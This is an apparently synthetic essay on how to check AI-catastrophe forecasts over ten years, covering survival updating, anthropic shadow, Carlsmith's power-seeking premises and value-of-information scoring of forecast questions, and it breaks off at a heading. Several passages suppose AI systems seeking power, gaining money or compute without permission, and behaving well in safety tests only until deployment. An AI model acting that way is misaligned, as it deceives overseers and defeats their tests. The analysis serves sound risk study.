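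Suppose Ana and Ben both give an 80% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100 and a 25% chance of catastrophe if it does. For simplicity, suppose they also expect any catastrophe to follow soon after arrival. They disagree only about timing. Ana gives a 20% chance that powerful AI arrives inside the ten-year window and a 60% chance that it arrives later, while Ben gives 60% and 20%. Multiplying by 25% gives Ana a 5% chance of catastrophe inside the window and 15% after it, and gives Ben 15% and 5%.

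| What they know in October 2036 | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| There has been no catastrophe | 15.8% | 5.9% |
| Powerful AI has not arrived | 18.75% | 12.5% |
| Powerful AI arrived some time ago and no catastrophe followed | close to 0% | close to 0% |

If powerful AI has not arrived, Ana thinks there is a 60 in 80 chance, or 75%, that it comes later, and 75% × 25% is 18.75%. Ben's chance is only 20 in 40, or 50%, and 50% × 25% is 12.5%. Each figure in the top row is an average of the two cases below it. Forecasters in 2036 will usually have some idea whether powerful AI has arrived, so they should use the row that applies instead of the simple subtraction.

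In the middle row the 25% is unchanged, so Ben's estimate falls only because he was wrong about the timing. To stay at 20%, he would have to push his dates back, raising his chance of arrival after 2036 from 50% to 80%. He might have good grounds for this, for instance if powerful AI seemed only a few years away. But if he moves his dates back every decade and never lowers his total, his forecast will never be tested.

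The bottom row depends heavily on the assumption that catastrophe comes quickly or not at all. Suppose the 25% risk is instead spread evenly over the 20 years after powerful AI arrives. If it had arrived in October 2028, there would have been eight years of exposure by the end of the window, and the remaining risk would be 16.7%. With an arrival in October 2035, there would have been only one year of exposure, and the remaining risk would be 24.1%. A forecaster therefore needs to record both whether and when exposure began.

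Hubinger gives at least a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within the decade his forecast covers, so he must give at least the same chance to dangerous AI arriving in that time. For people with his view, an uneventful decade could mean either that AI came late or that it was safer than they feared, and the two explanations have very different implications for the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, who expects AGI around 2050 if it comes at all, would not be surprised if ten years passed without dangerous AI.

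Nobody can directly observe whether an AI system could destroy civilization if it tried. In 2036, a pessimist might say that no system had yet been strong enough, while an optimist might say that such systems had existed for years. To avoid this dispute, they need to agree beforehand on an observable event from which to start counting years without a catastrophe.

#### A six-month test

One person did choose such an event, in a forum discussion about what could bring someone's p(doom) below 1%. The commenter promised to go below 1% if humanity was still alive six months after AI became able to write non-trivial papers in physics and mathematics. The commenter reasoned that such an AI could do decades of scientific work in months, at least in fields that need few physical experiments, such as AI safety. It would therefore either kill us quickly or help us solve the safety problem.

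The test is useful because it specifies an event, a time limit and a new estimate, and because the time limit starts at a level of capability instead of a calendar date. But to make the promised drop from 50% to below 1%, the commenter would need to think that over 99% of the danger falls before the end of those six months.

Another participant replied that surviving would rule out only the fastest scenarios, and that in others the danger would still be ahead. The first AIs able to write research papers might do it badly, and might not improve much for well over six months. They could be too slow or expensive to outproduce human scientists, or they could produce mediocre papers while progress still depended on a few brilliant people. Journals might fill up with papers that seem plausible but are worthless. An AI might even solve the safety problem on paper, and a careless company might ignore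 the solution.

The reply seems right to me. Suppose someone with a p(doom) of 50% puts 30 percentage points on fast scenarios and 20 on slow ones. Surviving the six months rules out the fast scenarios and leaves a risk of 20/70, or about 29%. Survival may also show, as the commenter said, that something was deeply wrong with their model of the world. But they would then have to fall back on other models, and few people who started out very worried would get a risk below 1% from every one of them.

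The word "non-trivial" was also too vague. Someone pointed to a report of an AI-written paper and asked whether the commenter now expected to die within six months. The commenter answered that the paper was not in maths or physics and that the AI had received too much help. Those distinctions are fair, but the commenter should have written them into the test, because without them two people could disagree about whether the six months had started.

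### The objection that survivors always see survival

Some people doubt that survival is evidence about the risk. Anyone looking back from 2036 will find that humanity has survived, because otherwise there would be nobody to look. If survivors see the same thing whether the risk was high or low, they may seem to learn nothing from surviving.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, develop this idea for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability P of occurring in some past period, and humans survive it with probability Q. Given that we exist, the probability that it occurred is

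PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

With P at 50% and Q at 10%, this comes to 1/11. Out of 200 planets like ours, a catastrophe would strike 100 and spare the inhabitants of only 10, so 110 planets would still have observers, and 10 of those would have a catastrophe in their past. The survivors would find a rate of 1 in 11 when the true chance was 1 in 2, underestimating it by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly wipe us out. They focus on natural risks and say that deep history is generally of little use for estimating man-made ones, so applying their argument to a decade of AI extends it. Still, Q would be zero for extinction by AI, so if the argument is sound, Ana shouldn't lower her estimate at all.

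The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have had different evidence. Long survival is evidence that deadly events are rare. But given that we survived, the record of past disasters tends to understate how common they are. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel, so the observed rate is a good guide. In his view, Ćirković and colleagues account only for the understatement.

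Suppose, for example, that people look back over eleven periods and find exactly one eruption, which humanity survived. The probability of this record is 11 × P × (1 − P)¹⁰ × Q. If P is 1/11, that is about 0.39 × Q, and if P is 1/2, it is about 0.005 × Q. The record favours 1/11 by about 72 to 1. Q cancels out of this ratio, so the ratio doesn't depend on how deadly the eruptions are.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet that faces no such risk. She could have discovered that humanity had died out, so her evidence is free of selection effects, and she will treat our long survival as a sign that fatal eruptions are rare. A human with the same geological records knows everything relevant that she knows. The human also knows "I am the one on Earth", but it's hard to see how that could be evidence about how often eruptions happen.

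This last step is open to dispute. Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who will ever live, and some theories hold that learning which person you are should shift your beliefs towards worlds with fewer people. On such a theory, your beliefs can't always match known chances both before and after you learn who you are. Thomas thinks they should match in ordinary situations, where we know who we are, but acknowledges that others will disagree. The forum post *against anthropic shadow* likewise concludes that counting past catastrophes is probably fine, but notes that many smart people accept the opposing argument and that its own criticism may be flawed.

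The case for updating seems even stronger for a ten-year test than for the geological record. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 and finds that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. This tells him almost nothing about their diet, because he chose them for having survived. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence about their diet. Someone who writes down an estimate in October 2026 and returns to it in 2036 is like the researcher who picked his subjects young, because she was alive when the test began and nothing guaranteed that she would live to the end of it.

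The averaging rule gives the same verdict. In 2026 Ana thinks there is a 95% chance of surviving the decade and a 5% chance of catastrophe. If she planned to stay at 20% after surviving, the average of her future estimates, counting catastrophe as 100%, would be

0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 100% = 24%.

If Ana's estimate stayed at 20% after ten years of survival, the probability-weighted average of her possible future estimates would be higher than the 20% she holds today. If it fell to 15.8%, the average would be 20%, as it should be. Survival is only weak evidence against her view because she thought it very likely. It would be equally weak evidence for an observer on Mars who would live through a catastrophe on Earth.

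Thomas applies the same reasoning to a 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who estimated the natural risk of human extinction from how long our species has survived. If humans have existed for 200,000 years, that record favours a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. He doesn't think the fact that we are the survivors weakens this result. The record is excellent evidence that the risk from asteroids and volcanoes is low, but it isn't evidence that the risk from powerful AI is low, because our ancestors were never exposed to it.

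## Turning the steps of a catastrophe scenario into observable indicators

An AI catastrophe would follow a chain of events, many of which people could observe years earlier. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes one such chain in six premises and gives a probability for each. In this scenario, people build capable AI systems with objectives nobody intended. The systems seek power because it would help them achieve almost any objective, and humanity permanently loses control to them.

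The premises concern what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. "Advanced" means they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. "Planning" means they make and carry out plans using models of the world. "Strategically aware" means those models represent fairly accurately the effects of gaining power over people. Each probability below assumes all the premises above it hold.

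| Premise | What must hold by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Total once this premise and all those above it are certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | APS systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 9.9% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 24.7% |
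| High-impact failures | Deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 38% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit every premise, and he leaves out other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using AI to do harm. A full p(doom) should therefore be somewhat higher than the product. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%.

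### What each observation can do to the total

If someone builds an affordable APS system, the 65% becomes 100% and the total becomes 5.1% ÷ 0.65, or 7.9%. If strong incentives to build such systems also become certain, the total rises to 9.9%. It can't go higher on this evidence alone, because four premises remain uncertain.

A decade of extraordinary progress in AI and enormous demand for it would therefore less than double the estimate. Someone starting in 2026 could probably raise her estimate by even less, since 65% now looks low for timelines. If she starts at 90% for timelines and 95% for incentives and keeps the other four figures, her estimate is 8.4%, and confirming both premises adds only 1.5 points. She should still track timelines, because years of exposure to the risk are counted from the arrival of APS systems.

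Most of the possible increase in the odds of this catastrophe would come from learning that alignment is hard and that people cannot correct failures. Learning that the timelines and incentives premises both hold would multiply the odds by about 2. Also learning that alignment is as hard as the third premise claims would bring the combined factor to about 6.

The later premises are also where sceptics disagree with Carlsmith. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports estimates that the company Good Judgment collected from superforecasters. Their medians were higher than his for timelines (80%), incentives (90%) and alignment difficulty (58%), but far lower for high-impact failures (25%), disempowerment (5%) and catastrophe (40%).

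Multiplying those medians gives about 0.2%, and confirming the premises about timelines and incentives would raise it to only 0.3%. If all of the first three premises came true, the superforecasters' product would be 0.5% and Carlsmith's 24.7%. The gap between them would have grown from about 5 percentage points to about 24, even though both sides had seen the same alarming events. Only evidence about what happens after someone deploys a misaligned system could bring their estimates much closer together.

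### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The 9.9% ceiling holds only if the later probabilities stay the same, but they depend on how, and especially when, the earlier premises come true. Carlsmith notes that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment, and that rapid capability gains would leave less time to learn from failures. If APS systems arrived in 2030 and alignment difficulty therefore rose from 40% to 60%, the total would be 14.8%. If they arrived slowly and turned out fairly easy to control, so that alignment difficulty fell to 20%, the total would be 4.9%, slightly below the original estimate even though two premises had come true.

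His 40% is presumably an average over early and late arrivals, so if early arrival would raise it, late arrival has to lower it. A forecaster who expects to change the estimate based on the arrival date should write down at least two values for alignment difficulty, one for arrival by 2036 and one for later arrival.

The probabilities assigned to the premises are also very unstable. Carlsmith found that low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and that his central estimate of the total moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Confirming the timelines premise changes the total by less than this variation in his central estimate.

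Multiplying many steps may also bias the answer downward. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may treat the later ones as more independent than they are. They are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. If each of six steps has a 95% chance but a cautious forecaster says 90%, she gets a product of 53% instead of 74%, and every extra step would make the error worse. Carlsmith tried to check for this with a three-premise version, which also came to about 5%, but he admits that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six.

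The superforecasters' overall median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the six premises. This looks like the same bias, but it may be partly a statistical artefact. Different people supplied the median for each premise, so the product needn't match what a typical forecaster would get by multiplying her own six numbers.

*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* traces the bias to the framing. The reviewer thinks Carlsmith treats catastrophe as something to avoid, when the harder task is to reach a state in which it is extremely unlikely. The framing matters because an outcome, whether doom or survival, looks unlikely when it is presented as a list of things that must all happen. For example, if humanity has to get four things right and has an 80% chance with each, it has a 59% chance of failing at least once.

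A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected more simply that a 5% estimate implies about 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too high. In the same discussion, Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim whole also has a risk, because it can hide how many things have to be true at once. That seems right, and splitting the claim also gives a ten-year test something to check. People can't observe the 5% itself, but they can observe steps such as a company deploying a planning system that takes control of something it shouldn't.

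### Starting from the ways humanity might survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and list four ways in which humanity could survive:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy us.
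- **Oversight:** some of these systems would destroy us, but we can reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the probabilities of failure, each given that the earlier stories have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of success, p(doom) is 6.25%. With a 90% chance it is 0.01%, and with a 10% chance it is 66%. They look a few thousand years ahead and count extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as destruction, but not AI systems merely holding political control, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's.

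They want to shift the burden of proof. A sceptic can easily call any one story of destruction speculative, but she also has to believe some story of survival, which may be just as speculative. If she gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance, she needs a more than 75% chance that alignment or oversight will work to keep p(doom) under 5%. This is a useful check on low estimates, but the problem with multiplying remains, because doom still requires every survival story to fail. Adding "some other survival story" at 50% would cut the 6.25% estimate to about 3%.

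The paper's stories are its more valuable contribution to a ten-year test, because each story and the difficulties the paper raises for it suggest something different to watch.

| Survival story | What to watch until 2036 | What would count against the story |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Gains from more computing power and from AI-generated training data | Capability keeps rising with investment |
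| Cultural plateau | Treaties, monitoring of AI chips, laws passed after accidents | A serious accident leads only to a fix and a fine |
| Alignment | How often systems pursue goals that their developers didn't intend | The rate holds steady or rises as systems become more capable |
| Oversight | How long developers take to control each new dangerous ability | The delay grows |

The same event can make one story less likely and another more likely. Serious accidents suggest that oversight is failing, but Cappelen and colleagues think they are among the more likely routes to a ban. In one of their scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes in AI development, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040.

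They expect an accident to be more likely to produce a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers couldn't easily have prevented it by adjusting the system. Even then, the response is hard to predict. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars keep getting bigger even though they kill over a million people a year. It is therefore unclear whether a major AI accident alone should raise or lower p(doom), so an indicator for such an accident needs to be paired with one for what governments do next.

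### Steps that no observation can settle

Some claims in an argument like Carlsmith's are empirical, so people can check them against the world as it is now. Others are conditional on future events, so forecasters can estimate them now and check them later. Still others are definitional and depend on what a word means, so a probability attached to one mostly reflects how the forecaster uses the word.

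The claim that "sufficiently capable AI will seek power" can easily become true by definition. This happens if a system turns out not to seek power and the speaker then says it wasn't capable enough. Nothing observed in a decade could then count against the claim. The speaker can avoid this by defining "sufficiently capable" beforehand without mentioning power.

The catastrophe premise is also definitional, or at least a judgement of value. Carlsmith describes it as substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics, and is particularly unwilling to defer to the superforecasters on it. Their 40% and his 95% could both be held whatever the evidence, yet replacing their figure with his more than doubles the superforecasters' product. It is best to decide at the start whether p(doom) includes permanent loss of control by definition. If it does, the premise drops out and Carlsmith's product becomes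 5.4%.

Definitions also affect the timelines premise. One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts, based on two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith had to average them. The superforecasters as a group gave an 80% chance to APS systems by 2070 but only 40% to artificial general intelligence by then. These answers are compatible because the thresholds differ, but Carlsmith wonders whether they differ enough to justify such a gap. A forecaster who wrote only "powerful AI arrives" could later claim to have meant either threshold.

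The alignment difficulty premise mixes the types. "Much harder" and "attractive to deploy" need definitions, and nobody can directly measure how hard it would have been to build a system that nobody built. But the premise has observable consequences, and these are enough to build an indicator.

### Finding the milestones that lead to others

A premise may have dozens of possible indicators. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for choosing among them. Researchers ask experts for milestones on the way to some event, and the experts then draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to those it would help bring about. The milestones chosen as warning signs, or canaries, are those with many outgoing arrows and those that every route to the event must pass through.

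They recommend asking machine learning researchers what their everyday methods can't do, then turning each limitation into a milestone. They advise against asking directly for milestones towards human-level AI, because that is outside these researchers' expertise. For election manipulation, they suggest interviewing people who run online political campaigns. Campaigners might say that voters stop chatting once they realize they are talking to a bot, which would make progress in conversational language a canary.

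Cremer and Whittlestone also tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as average adult performance on the main cognitive abilities that economically relevant tasks require. They took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts in several disciplines, but drew the arrows themselves and call the map "far from definitive". It gave three candidates:

- representing the separate elements of an input in a way that lets a system recombine them;
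- storing and reusing memories flexibly;
- reasoning about things that can't be seen, such as intentions.

They thought the first of these might underlie grammar and mathematical reasoning. AI systems have since become good at both, but it would be hard to say when they acquired the underlying ability. A judge can't easily check these canaries, because they describe what goes on inside a system. They also concern only capability, so in Carlsmith's argument they bear mainly on timelines and come under the 9.9% ceiling.

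The method could be more useful for the later premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, one of which is that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. This ability is a good candidate for a canary because it would have many outgoing arrows on a map of the alignment difficulty premise. A system with it could behave well only during tests and wait until after deployment to seek power. The ability would also make later test results harder to interpret.

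Cremer and Whittlestone recommend a low threshold for calling something a canary, since monitoring slightly too much is better than missing a major change. A low threshold makes sense for deciding what to monitor but works badly for deciding what should change p(doom), because a milestone that often appears without the event following it has a likelihood ratio close to 1. They also warn that the event might follow a canary too quickly for anyone to respond, and that a good account of the steps toward powerful AI could help people build it faster.

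### What makes an indicator usable

An indicator should be more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Rising sales of AI products fail this test because optimists and pessimists both expect them. The forecaster should write down the indicator's probability in each world beforehand. If she can't say which probability is higher, the indicator isn't ready to use. An accident, for example, has this problem if the indicator doesn't also specify the response to it.

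Each indicator, like the catastrophe itself, needs a written rule that a stranger could apply. For example, at a workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, about 20 forecasters and specialists discussed four scenarios for 2030, named and ranked the developments that would lead to each, and turned roughly the top twenty into forecast questions. To make it possible to judge whether a "moderate catastrophe" had occurred, the organizers defined it as a disaster, or a series of disasters within 30 days, that prompts a public statement of concern from a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

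An outsider could apply that rule in an afternoon. But it measures what politicians talk about, and some cabinet member somewhere will express concern about almost anything, so the answer may be weak evidence about the danger. Making a rule clearer often makes it less informative. Only five or six people forecast each question on average, and Metaculus cautions against treating the results as authoritative.

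The high-impact failures premise has an unusually clear threshold of $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. But by the time anyone could confirm it, Carlsmith's overall probability of catastrophe would be 38%. He expects smaller failures first that humans contain, such as deployed systems stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure. These smaller failures are better indicators because they leave time to respond.

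The last requirement is that an indicator be hard to manipulate without changing the underlying danger. A company can train a model to pass a published safety test, and a misaligned system with the goal of being deployed also has a reason to pass it. Carlsmith adds that such a system might keep behaving well long after deployment, until seeking power was worth the risk of detection. Good behaviour in tests is therefore easier to fake than a long record in uncontrolled use, although even that record could be misleading.

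### From a premise to a finished question

Take the alignment difficulty premise, which in conversation usually appears as "alignment is hard". If it is true, companies should sometimes release systems that passed their tests and then seek power in ways nobody wanted. If it is false, developers should find and remove most such tendencies before release. A question based on this difference might read:

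> Before 1 October 2036, will an AI system cause at least $1 billion of losses by obtaining money, computing power or control of other people's computers that no human had told or allowed it to obtain? The system counts only if its developer had already tested it for safety and released it to paying customers.

The threshold is a thousandth of the one in Carlsmith's high-impact failures premise, so a "yes" could come well before damage on that scale. To settle likely disputes, the rule also requires that the incident begin after the forecaster writes the question. Losses from all copies of one model within a year count together, in 2026 dollars. Thefts that a person ordered don't count. Three named judges decide, using reports by outside investigators who have seen the system's logs, because there will always be a temptation to blame human error. If the judges can't tell whether a person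 gave the order, the answer is "no", and the forecaster records the doubt.

Suppose she then gives such an incident a 40% chance if the alignment difficulty premise is true and a 10% chance if it is false, assuming in both cases that APS systems exist and companies want them. The likelihood ratio for a "yes" is therefore 4. Starting from Carlsmith's figures with timelines and incentives already confirmed, a "yes" would raise alignment difficulty from 40% to 73% and the total from 9.9% to 18%. A "no" would lower them to 31% and 7.6%. Her overall chance of a "yes" is 22%, so the weighted average of the two totals is 9.9%, as the averaging rule requires.

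These totals unrealistically leave the later premises unchanged. An incident of that size would also make high-impact failures more likely, while a strong response to it could make disempowerment less likely. She should therefore also ask whether, within two years of any such incident, the government of the developer's country will prohibit the release of systems with the same abilities until independent testers have approved them.

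## Ranking indicators by how much their answers would change the estimate

A forecaster who works through a catastrophe scenario premise by premise will end up with more indicators than she can follow for ten years. She can rank them by value of information (VOI), which measures how much she expects the answer to a question to change her estimate. This helps her avoid filling her list with alarming events that she is almost sure won't happen, or with likely events from which she may learn little.

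She needs three numbers for each indicator: her current p(doom), the chance that the indicator happens, and what her p(doom) would be if it did. The averaging rule then determines what her p(doom) would be if it didn't.

### Calculating the score

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, an FRI report, measure the size of each change with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to express how far apart two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no event, the distance between a present estimate p and a revised estimate q is

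**D = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))**

In percentage points, a move from 50% to 55% is the same size as a move from 0.1% to 5.1%. Measured by D, the second move is about 30 times as large, which seems right, since it turns a remote possibility into a serious one. If q is the right probability given the new evidence, D is also how much better a forecaster should expect to do on the logarithmic score by reporting q instead of p.

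VOI is the average of the two possible distances, weighted by how likely each answer is:

**VOI = P(yes) × D(if yes) + P(no) × D(if no)**

In FRI's example, someone's present estimate is 20%. She gives the indicator a 35% chance of happening and would move to 28% if it did. By the averaging rule, she would move to (20% − 0.35 × 28%) ÷ 0.65, or 15.7%, if it didn't. In base-10 logarithms, the distance for a "yes" is

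0.28 × log(0.28 ÷ 0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72 ÷ 0.80) = 0.0080.

| Answer | Chance | New estimate | Distance from 20% | Chance × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35% | 28% | 0.0080 | 0.0028 |
| No | 65% | 15.7% | 0.0027 | 0.0017 |

The last column adds up to a VOI of 0.0045. That number means little by itself, so FRI compares it with the most that anyone at 20% could learn. Suppose an infallible source told her whether the catastrophe will happen. She would have a 20% chance of moving to 100% and an 80% chance of moving to 0%, and the VOI of that answer is

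−0.20 × log(0.20) − 0.80 × log(0.80) = 0.217.

This quantity is the entropy of her present estimate, a measure of how uncertain she is. Percent of maximum VOI is VOI divided by entropy, here 2.08%, so she can expect the indicator to remove about a fiftieth of her uncertainty. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect this percentage.

#### Shocking events

Suppose the same person considers an event that would take her from 20% to 90%, but gives it only a 0.1% chance. The distance for a "yes" is 0.498, more than 60 times the distance in FRI's example. But that distance gets only a thousandth of the weight in the average, and a "no" would leave her at 19.9%. The score is 0.23% of the maximum, about a ninth of the score for the less dramatic indicator. She should still revise her estimate drastically if the event happened, but the low score means she shouldn't expect to learn much from waiting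 to see whether it does.

What counts as "very unlikely" depends on a person's starting p(doom). One superforecaster in FRI's study, whose p(doom) was 0.1%, gave a 0.5% chance to AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of banking, voting or other parts of ordinary life by 2030, but would raise p(doom) to 10% if it happened. The event scored 25% of the maximum because half of the forecaster's p(doom) (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%) came from futures in which it happens first. For someone whose p(doom) is 20%, an event with a 0.5% chance could never score above about 1.6%, even if it made catastrophe certain, because nearly all of that 20% would come from futures in which the event doesn't happen.

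The superforecaster's raw VOI was 0.0009, a fifth of the VOI in FRI's example, because someone with an estimate of 0.1% has little uncertainty to remove. Expressing VOI as a percentage of its maximum makes it possible to compare people with very different estimates. But a sceptic who scores an indicator at 25% might still end up with a far lower estimate than a worried person who scores it at 2%, whatever the answer.

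#### An incident question, scored

The question at the end of the previous section, about an AI system causing $1 billion of losses, scores 2.8% of the maximum. The forecaster gave a "yes" a 22% chance, and would move her estimate from 9.9% to 18% after a "yes" or to 7.6% after a "no". Learning for certain whether alignment is as hard as Carlsmith's premise claims would score 31%, so she would learn less than a tenth as much from the incident question as from settling that premise.

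A question about a less severe incident might score higher. Suppose she lowers the threshold to $10 million and gives the incident an 80% chance if alignment is hard and 40% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for a "yes" falls from 4 to 2, but the score rises to 4.3%, mostly because a "no" is now more informative. Ten years without even a $10 million incident would lower her estimate to 4.5%. Forecasters looking for warning signs easily overlook this because they tend to forget what would reassure them.

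### Building a tree in an interview

FRI's project, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, was the first to test whether a systematic search could find high-VOI questions about AI risk. It used the definition of extinction from FRI's 2022 tournament. The team interviewed 21 experts, most of them working on AI safety or governance, and three superforecasters.

Each interview lasted about an hour and produced a conditional tree, a simple diagram in which each event changes the probability of the events after it. It went roughly as follows:

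1. The interviewee gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100.
2. The interviewer asked for events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, that were at least 10% likely and would raise this probability a lot.
3. The interviewee chose the best event, or joined several with "and" or "or", and made it more concrete.
4. The interviewee gave a new probability of extinction, assuming the event had happened.
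5. Still assuming that it had happened, they repeated the exercise for a later date, often 2050, and then for a third, often 2070.

This produced a series of increasingly strong warning signs. If an interviewee started with a very high estimate, the interviewer sometimes asked for reassuring events instead. Interviewees could win $1,000 if a question based on their interview was among the most valuable.

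Few of the experts interviewed produced finished questions, and the team didn't ask them to. One expert proposed only that someone would develop advanced, planning, strategically aware AI in Carlsmith's sense. FRI's question writers turned this into whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such a system existed. If he was unavailable, a panel of experts would decide. The writers also moved thresholds or dropped conditions when an answer seemed too close to certain. Interviewees had tended to propose dramatic, improbable events, and McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the interviews encouraged this.

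They also regret not asking in the interviews how likely each event was. Someone building a tree alone should write down each event's probability straight away. Without these probabilities, she can't calculate the value of information (VOI) and is likely to be drawn to the most frightening scenario.

### The best and worst questions

The interviews led to 75 questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters first spent about a minute on each, then rated a smaller set at around 20 minutes per question. The smaller set had 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Not every forecaster answered every question. The group's average probability of extinction from AI was about 0.25%.

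| Question | Date | Average chance of "yes" | Average multiple of p(doom) after "yes" | Percent of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% |
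| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% |
| *Popular:* an AI passes a version of the Turing test set by a well-known bet | 2030 | 43% | 1.1 | 0.27% |
| *Popular:* an AI matches graduate students in a broad exam | 2040 | 53% | 1.0 | 0.14% |

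The best popular question, on whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

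The popular questions about the Turing test and the graduate exam scored low on VOI even though their outcomes were very uncertain, because the superforecasters would hardly have changed their p(doom) after either answer. VOI is meant to screen out questions that are interesting and hard to predict but have little bearing on catastrophe. People who use forecasting sites mostly choose questions for other reasons, so it isn't surprising that a deliberate search found better ones.

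Even the highest-scoring question would leave nearly 94% of the average superforecaster's uncertainty unresolved. Questions that score 1% or 2% can still be useful, since we are unlikely to learn what will happen by 2100 from any single event before 2036.

#### Different people, different rankings

Eleven experts who were more worried about AI, with an average estimate of 17%, also rated random selections of the questions. Their top question was whether there would still be no aligned AGI by 2070. It scored 14.71% with them and 0.37% with the superforecasters. The superforecasters' average p(doom) fell if the answer was "yes", perhaps because they took "no aligned AGI" to mean no AGI at all. The question should have distinguished between having no AGI and having only unaligned AGI.

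The graduate exam question scored 4.19% among the experts, 30 times its score among the superforecasters. The pathogen question scored only 0.18% among the experts. For every question in the study, at least one respondent expected to learn little or nothing from the answer. A forecaster therefore can't simply borrow another group's ranking, or even that of another person in her own group.

The experts' ratings are also discouraging for a ten-year test. Their questions due by 2030 averaged 0.63% of the maximum score, while those due between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9%. This difference remained when the team removed any single question or respondent. If scores added up, the answers to ten of the earlier questions would remove only about 6% of a concerned expert's uncertainty. The superforecasters saw little difference between early and late questions, at 1.2% and 1.5%. A test that runs to 2036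 would cover somewhat later events than the 2030 questions did, but the most informative answers may still come after it ends.

### How far to trust the scores

The ranking within the table is very uncertain. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two individual questions, in either group. The second-placed question ranks that high mainly because one superforecaster scored it at 25%. Without that answer, its average would be around 0.5%, below the pathogen question. Even without it, the interview questions due by 2030 would be roughly six times as informative as the popular ones, so the comparison between the two sets is more reliable than the order within them.

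The comparison may favour the interview questions, because most of them were selected for doing well in an earlier round, while the popular ones were selected for having many users. But for the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' one-minute scores in that round and their 20-minute scores two months later was only 0.03. This makes it less likely that the selection produced the advantage, but it also suggests that people's scores are unstable. The superforecaster who gave the second-placed question 25% in the later round had given it 1.8% in the earlier one, with identical wording.

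Part of the trouble is that conditional forecasts are hard to make. Many of the forecasters at first gave numbers that broke the averaging rule. The survey software prompted them to fix these, but they may not have thought carefully about the corrected numbers.

#### Averages that nobody holds

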